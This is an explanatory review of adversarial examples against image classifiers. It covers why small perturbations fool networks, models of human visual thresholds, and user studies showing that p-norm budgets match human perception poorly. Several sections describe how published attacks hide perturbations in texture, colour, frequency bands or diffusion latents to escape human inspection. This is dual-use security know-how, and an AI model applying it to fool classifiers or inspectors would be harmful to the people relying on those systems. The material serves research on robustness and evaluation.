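A change of one grey level at a single pixel is near or below the limit of what people can see in ordinary viewing. A classifier adds up 150,528 such changes, and when the sign of each change matches the sign of its weight, they all push the score in the same direction. A viewer has no such weights, so a pattern with matching signs and one with random signs both look like faint grain of the same strength, although the matching pattern moves the score 388 times as far as the random one typically does.

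People combine light from neighbouring points, so a faint change is easier to see when it covers a large patch evenly. Combining neighbouring points tends to cancel the panda perturbation, because it mostly alternates over short distances. Researchers have since measured how strong the pattern must be before people see it.

Goodfellow argues indirectly that human vision does not share the classifiers' weights. He reasons that if the brain worked like another model trained for the same task, perturbations would transfer to people too, and we would experience them as optical illusions. The absence of such illusions makes a strong resemblance unlikely, but it does not rule out a weak influence that only a controlled experiment would reveal.

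The linear argument also assumes that a perturbation stays equally hard to see as more pixels change. Its ∞-norm does stay the same, but Tanay and Griffin (2016) point out in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that this norm is the same for a change in one corner pixel and an equal change across the whole picture, even though people do not see the two changes as equal.

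### Random noise against real networks

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) derived the square-root gap between aligned and random changes for linear classifiers. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard extended the result to non-linear classifiers in *Robustness of classifiers* (2016). Their proof requires the decision boundary, the set of images where two labels tie for the highest score, to be nearly flat close to the image. Noise in a random direction then has to be about √n times as large as the smallest adversarial perturbation to change the label, measured by the 2-norm. For ImageNet networks, the factor is about 400. In one of their examples, an adversarial perturbation and random noise each made the network mistake a cauliflower for an artichoke, but the noise was plainly visible.

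Fawzi and colleagues also examined attackers who can combine only m randomly chosen patterns. The predicted perturbation is √(n/m) times the minimum, where n is the number of available dimensions, so an attacker who can use a hundredth of them needs a perturbation only 10 times the minimum. They tested this on four networks with 1,000 images each, for m as low as n/100, and the average perturbation was always within 10 percent of the prediction. In a looser demonstration, they built a perturbation entirely from faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", and the network labelled the result a pineapple. A perturbation can therefore be mostly random, or contain readable words, and still fool a classifier while remaining faint.

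Training on random noise also does little to defend a classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on digits with a random change of plus or minus ε at each pixel. It mislabelled 86.2 percent of adversarial digits, compared with 89.4 percent when trained without the noise. Training on adversarial digits reduced the rate to 17.9 percent. The random changes nearly cancelled in the sums that the network computes, so training with noise rarely included a difficult case.

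### How close to linear are real networks?

Engineers build networks largely from linear pieces because they are easy to train. When Goodfellow and colleagues changed an image of a digit step by step along its sign pattern, the scores followed nearly straight segments, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range. The flat boundaries that Fawzi and colleagues relied on also suggest that networks behave almost linearly. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, found that the average size of a network's slopes closely predicted how vulnerable it was, even to attacks that take many steps.

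The transfer of adversarial examples between models also gives some support to the linear explanation. When a maxout network and a simple linear classifier both mislabelled the same adversarial digit, they chose the same wrong label 84.6 percent of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that this happens because deep networks learn roughly the same weights as a linear classifier trained on the same data. They also tested a radial basis function network, which gives a high score only to inputs close to a stored template. By the same measure, it agreed with the maxout network 54.3 percent of the time. It still mislabelled 55.4 percent of adversarial images, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2 percent. Their attempts to build deeper versions that resisted attack failed because the networks trained poorly.

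The linear approximation gets worse as the perturbation budget grows. Mądry and colleagues found that for small budgets, the loss is often linear enough that a single gradient step comes close to matching many. As the budget grew, the perturbations they found were less and less aligned with the original gradient. Some even pointed against it, a direction in which the linear approximation predicts a lower loss.

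### Tanay and Griffin's objection

Tanay and Griffin accept that small changes add up. They deny that this is enough to explain adversarial images, because the original score also grows with the number of inputs. For a linear classifier, the smallest change per pixel that reaches the boundary is

ε = |s| / (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

Adding pixels makes attacks easier only if the sum of the weights grows faster than the score. Tanay and Griffin enlarged handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, added some noise and trained a linear classifier on each size. The larger images had about 50 times as many pixels. Fooling the classifier on 99 percent of the digits still took almost the same average change per pixel, about 0.16 of the brightness range, and the perturbations looked equally strong at both sizes.

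They also constructed a classification problem with no adversarial images. Each picture has 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half and gives each of the 5,000 pixels on the right a weight near 1. Changing all 5,000 by one grey level shifts the score by about 20, but the score has to shift by about 2,500 to reach the boundary. An attacker would have to turn the right half mid-grey to do that, and then people couldn't tell which class the picture belongs to either.

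One explanation for real cases is that the boundary lies close to the data because it is tilted. Pictures vary a great deal in some respects and hardly at all in others. In the MNIST digits, for example, the top-left pixel is always black. A classifier can give that pixel an enormous weight, which increases the sum of the weights in the formula, without changing its score for any ordinary digit. An attacker who brightens the pixel very slightly will then shift the score a long way.

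Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018), in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, produced this weakness on purpose. They took a linear classifier for 3s and 7s and added to it larger and larger multiples of a pattern that hardly occurs in the training images. The perturbation needed to fool the classifier shrank while its error rate on ordinary digits stayed at 2.0 percent, so test accuracy does not reveal this kind of vulnerability.

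Ordinary training can also tilt a boundary. If nothing penalises large weights, a classifier may use rare, faint patterns to fit peculiarities of its training images. Tanay and Griffin found that fooling a linear classifier on the 3s and 7s took obvious perturbations when the penalty was strong, but only faint, noise-like ones when it was weak. Karpathy also found that a strong penalty made linear classifiers harder to fool, using small ImageNet pictures. It is less clear that such penalties help deep networks, and Goodfellow reports that they did not protect the ones he tested. A possible explanation is Tanay and Griffin's finding that, even for linear classifiers, the penalty helps only when it applies directly to the weights on pixels.

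Close to a given image, a deep network behaves much like a linear classifier whose weights are the network's slopes at that image, even though it need not be linear everywhere. The evidence for this is good when perturbations are small. This local linearity explains why the fast gradient sign method works and why random noise does not. It does not explain why the slopes are so large compared with the distance to the decision boundary, so the objection that linear examples may not apply to deep networks still stands on that point.

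Simon-Gabriel and colleagues give part of the missing explanation. Before training, engineers usually set a network's weights at random, with a typical size of 1/√n for a unit with n inputs, so that scores stay about the same size regardless of n. The sizes of n such weights add up to a total that grows as √n, so aligned changes shift the score more in larger images. Because the score itself does not grow, larger images are easier to attack. In the 224 × 224 example, the weights would be about 0.0026 instead of 0.01, and aligned changes would shift the score by 1.5 instead of 5.9, still 388 times as much as random changes would. They proved the √n growth for untrained networks of most common designs. In their experiments, it persisted after training but faded when they penalised large slopes more heavily.

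Recent measurements also suggest that image size matters. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank detailed pictures of seeds, food and computer-generated scenes to four sizes, from 64 to 400 pixels a side, and trained separate networks for each size, 192 in all. The average squared change per pixel needed to fool a network was generally smaller for larger pictures. Tanay and Griffin's enlarged digits gave a different result, perhaps because enlarging a digit adds no real detail, while a larger photograph contains more. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of image space or the design of the networks.

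Other researchers look for the cause in what networks learn. Some point to faint patterns that do help predict the label. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that networks pack more features into their units than the units can keep apart, and note that the field has reached no consensus. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the images that a network confidently assigns to one label and measured how many independent directions they can vary in. For a standard ImageNet network, the images could vary in over 130,000 of the 150,528 available directions, compared with about 20 for natural photographs of one class. A region that extends in so many directions passes close to almost any picture. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions resisted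 attacks better, as expected under this account, though the correlation does not show which causes the other.

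## Visual thresholds and the attacks designed around them

Whether people notice a change to a pixel depends on what surrounds it. A change of 10 grey levels may be invisible in gravel and obvious in a clear sky, but its p-norm is 10 in both cases. Some attacks therefore replace the p-norm with models of human vision. Many of these models come from image and video compression, where engineers also want to alter pixels without anyone noticing.

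### The just noticeable difference

The just noticeable difference (JND) is the smallest change that an average observer detects under stated viewing conditions. There is no sharp border between visible and invisible changes, because the chance of detection rises gradually with size. Suppose a viewer repeatedly sees an original and an altered picture side by side and has to pick the altered one. The results might look like this:

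| Change, in grey levels | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices | 52% | 60% | 75% | 90% | 99% |

Guessing alone would give a score of 50 percent. Experimenters often take 75 percent as the threshold, which makes the just-noticeable difference (JND) 3 grey levels here. If the viewer guesses whenever they see nothing, a score of 75 percent means they saw the change in half the trials. Even at 2 grey levels, they saw it in one trial out of five. Staying just under the JND therefore reduces an attacker's risk of detection without eliminating it.

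The whole curve moves with the viewing conditions. People detect smaller changes on a good screen, from close up and with more time. They also detect changes much more easily when comparing two pictures side by side than when judging a single picture without having seen the original.

### Hits, false alarms and d′

When viewers judge single pictures, their answers also depend on how readily they say "altered". Psychologists separate this readiness from the ability to see the change by recording two rates. The hit rate is the share of altered pictures that the viewer calls altered, and the false-alarm rate is the share of unaltered pictures that the viewer calls altered. The sensitivity index combines them:

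d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations: z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Three imaginary viewers show how it works:

| Viewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50% | 16% | 0 − (−1) = 1 |
| Suspicious | 84% | 50% | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Unable to see the change | 84% | 84% | 1 − 1 = 0 |

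The cautious and suspicious viewers are equally able to see the changes, but the suspicious one identifies far more of the altered pictures. The third viewer can't see the changes at all and identifies 84 percent of the altered pictures by guessing.

A hit rate alone is therefore hard to interpret. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) describes an attack on models that answer questions about pictures. Participants labelled 25 altered and 25 clean images as "perturbed" or "clean". With a budget of 16 grey levels, they flagged 42 percent of the altered images, which the paper counts as 58 percent passing a human check. d′ would be about 0.8 if they also flagged 16 percent of the clean images, but 0 if they flagged 42 percent. With a budget of 8, they flagged 27.4 percent of the altered images and more of the clean ones than before, so the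 smaller perturbation was harder to see.

In a second test, ten participants each saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, and had to select the 20 most perturbed. The experimenters told them that exactly half were perturbed, although all 40 were. Participants selected one older attack's images 84 percent of the time and the new attack's about 30 percent. The test ranks the four attacks by visibility, but it cannot show that any of them is hard to see, because participants had to select half the images however visible the changes were.

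### Background brightness

Weber's law, a nineteenth-century finding about the senses, holds that the smallest change a person can notice is a fixed proportion of the starting level. If a viewer can just detect 2 extra units of light against a background of 100, they need 4 against a background of 200. Gustav Fechner derived from this that perceived brightness grows with the logarithm of light intensity, so equal ratios of intensity look like equal steps in brightness.

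For digital images, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *GreedyFool*, use a formula from image compression that gives a threshold T in grey levels for a background of brightness I:

T = 17(1 − √(I/127)) + 3, for I up to 127

T = 3(I − 127)/128 + 3, for I above 127

In black, the square root is 0, so the threshold is 17 + 3 = 20. At 127, the bracket in the first line is 0, so the threshold is 3. In white, the second line gives 3 + 3 = 6.

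| Background brightness | 0 | 32 | 64 | 127 | 191 | 255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, in grey levels | 20 | 11.5 | 7.9 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |

The second line simplifies to 3(I + 1)/128, or about 2.3 percent of the pixel value, which is essentially Weber's law. Below mid-grey the threshold rises again as the background gets darker. One reason is that a single grey level on an ordinary screen adds much less light near black than near white, and reflections from the room easily hide such small differences.

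Among the usual attack budgets, 2 is below the formula's threshold at every brightness, and 4 exceeds it for backgrounds between about 113 and 169. The budget of 8 that RobustBench uses for its best-known ranking exceeds it for every background brighter than about 63, which is three quarters of the range. Many "imperceptible" perturbations should therefore be visible on plain grey surfaces to someone who looks for them.

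But the formula describes only plain grey surfaces. It leaves out texture, colour and the fineness of the pattern, all of which change the threshold a great deal. It has no term for the screen, the viewing distance, the time allowed or the task. It also treats each pixel separately, although a viewer has many chances to notice a perturbation that covers thousands of pixels.

Papers define I differently. Liu and colleagues use the brightest value in the 3 × 3 square around a pixel, so a black pixel next to a mid-grey one gets a threshold of 3 instead of 20. *Perception Improvement for Free* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2020) uses a local average. The first line of its formula also lacks the final "+ 3", probably because of a misprint, so the threshold is 0 at mid-grey and 3 just above it.

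### Texture

A busy background hides changes that would be obvious on a smooth one, an effect called masking. Luo and colleagues built their measure of distance on it. For each pixel, they take the standard deviation (SD) of the nine values in the surrounding 3 × 3 square and divide the change by it:

D = |δ₁|/SD₁ + |δ₂|/SD₂ + … + |δₙ|/SDₙ

If the standard deviation is 1 on a painted wall and 40 in gravel, a change of 40 in the gravel adds no more to the distance D than a change of 1 on the wall. The attack estimates how much a change at each pixel would widen the gap between the target label's score and the next highest, and multiplies this by the pixel's standard deviation. It changes the 20 pixels with the highest products by 1 percent of the brightness range, recalculates, and repeats until D reaches a limit. Luo and colleagues set the limit at 70 in their robustness tests because they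 judged that smaller distances would attract little attention.

The standard deviation is a crude measure of texture. In a flat square it is 0, so the penalty for any change becomes infinite. It also does not distinguish gravel from a clean edge. A square containing the edge between a black roof and a white sky has a very high standard deviation, but a stray grey pixel on that edge is easy to see.

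Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, use entropy instead. They sort the grey values around each pixel into bins and compute

S = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of pixels in each bin. In a flat region every pixel falls into one bin and S is 0. A clean edge between two flat regions fills two bins, so S is at most log 2, or about 0.7. A texture that fills eight bins equally has an S of about 2.1. Entropy therefore separates edges from texture better than the standard deviation does, although Göpfert and colleagues still noticed faint artefacts around strong edges in their own images.

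Their attack repeats the gradient sign step but changes only pixels whose entropy exceeds a cutoff. Changing fewer pixels means changing each one more, which takes more steps. They showed this by applying random masks to a photograph of an umbrella that they wanted the network to label a slug. With a mask of average strength 0.43 (where 1 means attacking the whole picture at full strength), the attack took 14 steps. At 0.14 it took 17, and at 0.04 it took 86.

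They then tested the entropy attack on 35 people. They made two altered versions of each of 80 ImageNet photographs, one with the ordinary iterative attack and one with the entropy attack. Inception v3 gave a chosen wrong label a score of 0.99 for both versions. They placed each original beside itself and beside each altered version, which made 240 pairs. Participants saw every pair for five seconds, in random order, and clicked "Identical" or "Different".

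Viewers called image pairs identical almost always when they truly were, more than half the time for the entropy attack, and less than half the time for the ordinary attack. All these differences were statistically significant, so hiding changes in texture made them harder to notice.

Göpfert and colleagues also concluded that viewers did not perceive the entropy images as different from the originals, which their own data contradict. They compared the responses with 50 percent, as if a viewer who saw no difference would toss a coin. Such a viewer would click "Identical" as often as for the truly identical pairs, which is nearly always. Participants clicked it significantly less often for the entropy images, so they must have seen the changes in some of them. (The study reports an effect size called Cohen's d, of 2.29. It compares participants' responses to the two attacks and is not the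 same as d′.)

### Fine and coarse patterns

Sensitivity also depends on how fine a pattern is. Vision scientists measure fineness in cycles per degree, the number of pairs of light and dark stripes that fit into one degree of the visual field, about the width of a little finger at arm's length. People see faint patterns best at a few cycles per degree and less well when the patterns are coarser or finer. Hardly anyone can see stripes finer than about 60 cycles per degree.

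At a distance of 60 centimetres, one degree of visual angle covers about 40 pixels of a common desktop monitor. A perturbation that alternates between light and dark at every pixel therefore has 20 cycles per degree, well above the most visible range. If the viewer enlarges the picture to 400 percent, the same perturbation has 5 cycles per degree and is much easier to see, so a perturbation that is invisible in a thumbnail can become visible when someone zooms in.

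*Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020) uses visual thresholds to make universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a classifier on most images. It splits the perturbation into frequency bands and derives a just-noticeable difference (JND) for each from a model of contrast sensitivity. Perturbations in the middle and high bands could be both effective and nearly imperceptible, while those in the low bands were easier to see. Other attacks also try to avoid visible changes. According to *DASH* (2025), the SSAH attack penalises changes to the coarse parts of an image, and AdvDrop removes fine detail that people cannot see instead of adding noise.

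Fine patterns also lose the most to JPEG compression. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026), which concerns perturbations that protect personal photographs from image generators, found that compression at a quality setting of 50 kept 56.5 percent of the energy in the finest patterns and at least 95 percent in the coarsest. An attacker who hides a perturbation in fine detail therefore risks losing it when someone saves the image as a JPEG.

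Which frequencies fool a network also depends on its type. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) filtered adversarial images and found that middle and high frequencies fooled convolutional networks, the older type used in most of the experiments so far. Low and middle frequencies fooled transformers, a newer type that divides a picture into patches and relates them to one another. Hiding a perturbation in the finest detail should therefore work less well against transformers.

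### Colour

People are most sensitive to changes in green, less sensitive to red, and least sensitive to blue. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2019), in *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance*, demonstrate this with a bright green square. They added random noise of up to 15 levels to the green values of one copy and the same noise to the blue values of another. The noise is visible only in the first copy, although both changes are the same size by every p-norm.

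To account for this, they measured each change with CIEDE2000, an international standard for how different two colours look. It combines differences in lightness (L), colourfulness (C) and hue (H):

ΔE = √((ΔL/S_L)² + (ΔC/S_C)² + (ΔH/S_H)² + R)

The scaling factors S and the correction R come from large studies of human colour judgments. The faster attack, PerC-AL, starts from the original image and alternates between two kinds of step. It moves the image towards the attacker's chosen wrong label until the classifier gives that label, then moves the image back towards the original colours. It keeps the successful image with the smallest total colour difference from the original.

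Zhao and colleagues compared PerC-AL with Carlini and Wagner's attack on 1,000 photographs, using Inception v3. Both attacks fooled the classifier on every photograph. PerC-AL, which was designed to be less visible, halved the total colour difference from 114 to 57. However, its perturbations were twice as large by the ∞-norm, which measures the largest change to any single value, at about 17 levels compared with about 8.

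Zhao and colleagues did not test on people whether the smaller colour difference made the changes harder to notice. The totals are square roots of summed squares over 299 × 299 pixels, so dividing by 299 gives a typical difference per pixel, which was 0.38 for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 0.19 for PerC-AL. By a common rule of thumb, people begin to notice a ΔE of about 1. Both attacks were well below that on average, though single pixels may have been far above it. Zhao and colleagues expected little benefit when perturbations are small. The gain probably matters more for attacks that aim for a confident wrong label. In the most demanding setting, the typical difference was 0.81 for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 0.39 for PerC-AL.

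They also found that the method works poorly in smooth regions with dull colours, such as a grey sky, where neither texture nor colour hides the changes. The approach is still in use. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), for example, uses an older colour-distance formula to match a patch on a traffic sign to the colours around it.

### Different limits for different pixels

Most attacks that map a visual threshold for each pixel do not strictly require every change to stay below it.

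Zhang, Qiao and colleagues (2020), in *AdvJND*, compute a map from brightness and texture, square its values to sharpen the contrast between smooth and busy regions, and rescale it so that the largest value equals the budget ε. They then cut every value below ε/2 to a quarter. Take three pixels with thresholds of 4, 8 and 16 grey levels and a budget of 51, which is a fifth of the brightness range and the largest they used:

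| Threshold | Squared | Rescaled to a maximum of 51 | Final change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 64 | 12.8 | 3.2 |
| 16 | 256 | 51 | 51 |

The first two pixels stay well below their thresholds, but the third changes by more than three times its threshold. The map determines where the changes go, but their size still depends on ε. Zhang and colleagues say they dropped the absolute thresholds because changes that small would rarely fool the network.

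At this budget, the ordinary iterative attack cut Inception v3's accuracy on ImageNet photographs from 97.8 to 1.3 percent, and the version with the map cut it to 2.4 percent. The map weakened the attack more on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothes on plain backgrounds, because these pictures have little texture to hide changes in. The ordinary attack left accuracy at 5.7 percent, and the modified one left it at 16.6 percent. Zhang and colleagues judged visual quality from example pictures and did not test viewers.

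Wang and colleagues limit each pixel's change to its visual threshold, computed from brightness and texture, multiplied by a constant. They chose constants between 2.2 and 2.35 so that their attacks would transfer about as well as ordinary ones with a budget of 14. They justified this with informal observations that occasionally exceeding the thresholds does not look very bad. A second version of the attack sets limits on fine and coarse patterns in blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, the same blocks that JPEG uses.

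Ten volunteers saw altered pictures next to the originals for two seconds and rated their quality from 1 to 5. For the fast gradient sign method, the average rating was 1.79. Limits based on brightness and texture raised it to 2.88, and limits based on frequency raised it to 3.79. Success rates on other networks stayed between 28 and 30 percent. Ratings improved by similar amounts for two stronger attacks. Wang and colleagues call the frequency-based images "almost imperceptible", but on their scale a 4 means slight distortion and only a 5 means almost none, so the typical volunteer evidently noticed some distortion.

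GreedyFool combines the most factors. Liu and colleagues estimate how visible a change to each pixel would be from the brightness threshold, the local standard deviation and the colour channel. The channel weights are 0.587 for green, 0.299 for red and 0.114 for blue, so a change in blue is treated as about a fifth as visible as the same change in green. The attacker needs only the model's scores. An evolutionary search starts with 200 random single-pixel changes and improves them over 60 generations. The attack then applies the changes that move the score most relative to their estimated visibility, until the label changes.

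The cost guides the search but does not cap any change, so GreedyFool always succeeds, and its changes can be very large. It altered only one or two pixels in each of ten example pictures from CIFAR-10, in one case by 247 of the 255 possible levels. The formula's brightness thresholds never exceed 20, so the attack relies on texture to hide such a change, or on viewers not minding a single odd dot.

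Sixty people rated how noticeable the changes were from 0 to 10, with up to five seconds per picture. GreedyFool got the lowest average score in all ten classes, ahead of Luo and colleagues' method and an attack that changes one pixel without regard to visibility. This supports designing attacks that combine several limits of vision. The test does not show whether the changes were invisible because, as described, it included no unaltered pictures for a baseline score.

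Threshold maps are still in use. *SEGA* (2025) uses one to remove the most visible parts of a perturbation, in an attack on models that rate image quality.

### Frequency and diffusion attacks since 2025

Recent attacks more often use mathematical image models or image generators than measured thresholds to define what looks natural. IFAP, for example, matches the perturbation's mix of fine and coarse patterns to that of the photograph. Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026), in *Frame the adversary*, build perturbations from Gabor functions, small striped patches that differ in position, width and direction. Cells in the visual system respond to similar patterns, and they give this as one reason for the choice. However, the weights in their budget depend on how much the patches overlap mathematically, not on how well people see them. They compare image quality using SSIM, which cannot replace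 tests with viewers. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) reports better values on two learned measures of visual similarity, but states that these do not establish imperceptibility to people.

Other attacks use diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. Many of these models work on a compressed version of the picture, called a latent code, which a decoder turns back into pixels. In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) encode a photograph with the encoder from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, then adjust the code until a classifier misclassifies the decoded picture. A penalty discourages pixel changes of more than 16 levels but does not forbid them. The resulting perturbations are mostly smooth and coarse, which helps them survive resizing and fool other networks.

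Shaar and colleagues computed perturbations on one ImageNet network and tested them on nine, including the original. Their attack succeeded 89.9 percent of the time on average, compared with 83.4 percent for P2FA, which changes pixels directly, and 51.1 percent for DiffAttack, an earlier method that uses a diffusion model. The gain was largest on transformers. These success rates don't measure visibility, and the changes may be noticeable. By the brightness formula, a change of 16 levels is above the threshold on all but nearly black backgrounds, and a smooth, coarse pattern is easier to see than very fine detail.

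*IDATA* (2026) also works on the latent code but changes only its coarse component, because changes to the fine component produced visible artefacts. This is probably compatible with the finding that fine patterns are harder to see, because a pattern that is fine in the latent code is coarser in the image. In Stable Diffusion, each position in the code covers 8 × 8 pixels, so the finest possible alternation repeats every 16 pixels. On the monitor described above, that is 2.5 cycles per degree, close to where human vision is most sensitive.

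*SCOOTER* (2025), the largest test of such methods on human viewers, collected more than 30,000 ratings of unrestricted attacks, which set no p-norm limit. Diffusion-based attacks generally did better than attacks that change colours, but people could easily tell the altered images from real ones. Attacks with high success rates against models were not reliably hard for viewers to see.

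## How imperceptibility is measured and how well the measures match people

Attackers who limit a perturbation to a budget ε usually assume that every image within distance ε of the original looks the same to people. Defenders who prepare only for attacks within this budget also need every image further away to look different. *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 32 papers on adversarial images. Of these, 27, each with more than 100 citations, used a p-norm as the distance. About a fifth of the 27 asserted without evidence that p-norms match perception, half used a p-norm because other papers did, and the rest gave no reason.

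### Missed attacks and false threats

A missed attack is an altered image that people cannot tell from the original but that lies outside the budget. A defender who considers only images within the budget will not have prepared for it, and a human inspector will not catch it. A false threat is an image inside the budget that looks different from the original. An inspector would notice it, so a defender who trains a model to resist it may be wasting effort.

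A p-norm limit can exclude an attack that shifts a whole photograph one pixel to the right. Side by side, the two pictures look the same, though a viewer who flicked between them in place would see a small jump. A p-norm compares each pixel with the one now in its position, so the measured change is large wherever the brightness changes sharply. At the edge of a black roof against a white sky, a pixel can change by the full 255 levels. In the extreme case, a picture of a fence with black and white stripes one pixel wide, the shift swaps black and white at every pixel. By every p-norm, the shifted fence is then as far from the original as an all-white picture is from an all-black one. An ∞-norm limit would have to be 255 to allow this shift, and that limit would allow every possible picture.

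Small shifts and rotations can also fool classifiers. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) reproduces two examples by Engstrom and colleagues, in which a network mistook a slightly moved dog for a cat and a slightly moved horse for a truck. In each 32 × 32 picture, the movement changed at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values, and the largest change was at least 87 percent of the brightness range. Defences designed for perturbations with small p-norms failed against such images.

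### When people give a different label

Sharif and colleagues also looked for an extreme kind of false threat, images within a budget that people label differently from the original. They recruited 399 people in the United States and asked each to label 25 small pictures. One group saw originals, a second saw pictures altered to fool only a network, and a third saw pictures altered by a similar amount but designed to mislead people too. A team member made the third group's handwritten digits by editing the originals manually. For the CIFAR-10 photographs, the team used gradient attacks steered towards changes that an automatic similarity measure rated as mild for the second group and severe for the third.

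The table gives the percentage of correct labels:

| Size of the change | Originals | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0-norm, 4 to 5 percent of pixels (digits) | 95 | 97 | 3 |
| 2-norm of 6 (photographs) | 93 | 89 | 57 |
| ∞-norm of about 25 levels (photographs) | 91 | 79 | 36 |

The digits are the clearest case, because an average of about 35 changed pixels is enough for a short pen stroke that, in the right place, turns one digit into another. The 0-norm does not distinguish this stroke from scattered changes to the same number of pixels, which hardly affected people's answers.

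The results for photographs depend on large budgets. A 2-norm of 6, spread evenly over 3,072 values, changes each value by about 28 levels, and both photograph budgets are more than three times the usual 8 levels. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that smaller budgets might be too small to mislead people, but might also rule out many attacks on networks. Bartoldson and colleagues later found images that people mislabelled at 8 levels, so the problem remains at the usual budget, at least for attacks on models trained to resist them.

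Labelling is also a lenient test of visibility, because people may see specks scattered over a 7 and still call it a 7. The 97 percent in the second column shows that the changes preserved the label, but not whether anyone noticed them.

### Measuring where people begin to notice

Sen and colleagues instead measured the just noticeable difference for different kinds of change. They took three ImageNet photographs that are popular in attack papers (a panda, a macaw and a cat), resized each to 299 × 299 pixels, and altered each in ten directions. A direction is a fixed pattern of change that a viewer can make stronger or weaker.

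Two directions changed the red value of one pixel, either at the centre of the picture or at a random position. Two more changed 288 red values, either at random positions or around the animal's eyes. Another two changed all three colours of 96 pixels (also 288 values), either scattered or in a central box of 8 × 12 pixels. The seventh changed a central box of 101 × 101 pixels, and the eighth changed the whole picture. These eight directions made dark values brighter and bright values darker, all by the same number of levels. The last two came from attacks on Inception v3, one by the fast gradient sign method and one by projected gradient descent.

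Participants began with the original picture and used an arrow key to strengthen the change one step at a time, and they could also step back. They submitted the picture once it looked just noticeably different, or gave up if they saw no difference after 128 steps. Each person completed 30 such trials and four attention checks, in which heavy noise suddenly appeared at step 20. Sen and colleagues kept only people who responded between steps 18 and 22 in all four checks, which left 42 of the 68 participants.

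Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, an earlier paper on the same data, give more of the individual thresholds. These are medians, in grey levels:

| Picture | What changed | Values changed | Noticed at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Scattered red values | 288 | 62 |
| Cat | Red values around the eyes | 288 | 37 |
| Cat | Small box, all colours | 288 | 35 |
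| Cat | Large box, all colours | 30,603 | 12 |
| Panda | Scattered red values | 288 | 57.5 |
| Panda | Scattered pixels, all colours | 288 | 31 |
| Panda | Large box, all colours | 30,603 | 6 |
| Panda | Whole picture, all colours | 268,203 | 9.5 |

At any given strength, the first three changes to the cat are the same size by every p-norm, because each alters 288 values by the same amount. Yet people noticed the change around the eyes at a strength of 37 levels and the scattered one only at 62, a difference that no p-norm can account for.

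The last two rows also count against p-norms. Changing more values by the same amount never makes a p-norm smaller, so if p-norms matched what people notice, people would notice a change to the whole picture at least as early as a change to part of it. In the panda picture, however, they noticed the change to the large box first. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the box stood out against the black and white fur.

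### The ratio κ

If a measure of distance matched perception, every just noticeable image would lie at the same distance from the original, whatever the direction. Sen and colleagues express the departure from this ideal as a ratio:

κ = (largest distance at which people begin to notice a change) / (smallest distance at which they do)

A perfect measure has a κ of 1. A κ of 14 means that people begin to notice one kind of change at 14 times the distance of another. The following values use the median threshold in each direction and leave out trials in which participants gave up:

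| Measure | Panda | Macaw | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | 73,853 | 49,559 | 46,460 |
| 2-norm | 142.6 | 95.7 | 89.7 |
| 3-norm | 17.8 | 11.9 | 11.2 |
| ∞-norm | 14 | 14.3 | 14 |
| Earth mover's distance | 68,457 | 48,210 | 42,919 |
| Structural similarity | 27,913 | 56,933 | 11,786 |
| Network features (2-norm) | 512 | 683 | 381 |

(The published value for the macaw's 1-norm is 499,559, but the other figures imply 49,559, so the extra digit is probably a misprint. Earth mover's distance is the least effort it takes to rearrange one set of brightness values into another.)

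The panda shows why the values differ so much. Changing *n* values by *a* levels each gives a *p*-norm of *a* × *n*^(1/*p*). People noticed a change to all 268,203 values at 9.5 levels. The published ratios imply that those who noticed a change to a single red value did so at about 34.5 levels. Both changes are only just visible, but by the 1-norm the change to all the values is 268,203 × 9.5 / 34.5, or about 73,850, times as large as the change to one. It is 143 times as large by the 2-norm and 18 times by the 3-norm. By the ∞-norm, which doesn't depend on how much of the picture changes, the change to all the values is smaller than the change to one.

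People notice a widespread change earlier than an isolated one, but the difference is much smaller than the 1-norm implies. The 3-norm is a reasonable compromise, and in the earlier paper its values were the most consistent across the just noticeable images, though nothing in the theory of vision gives a reason to prefer it.

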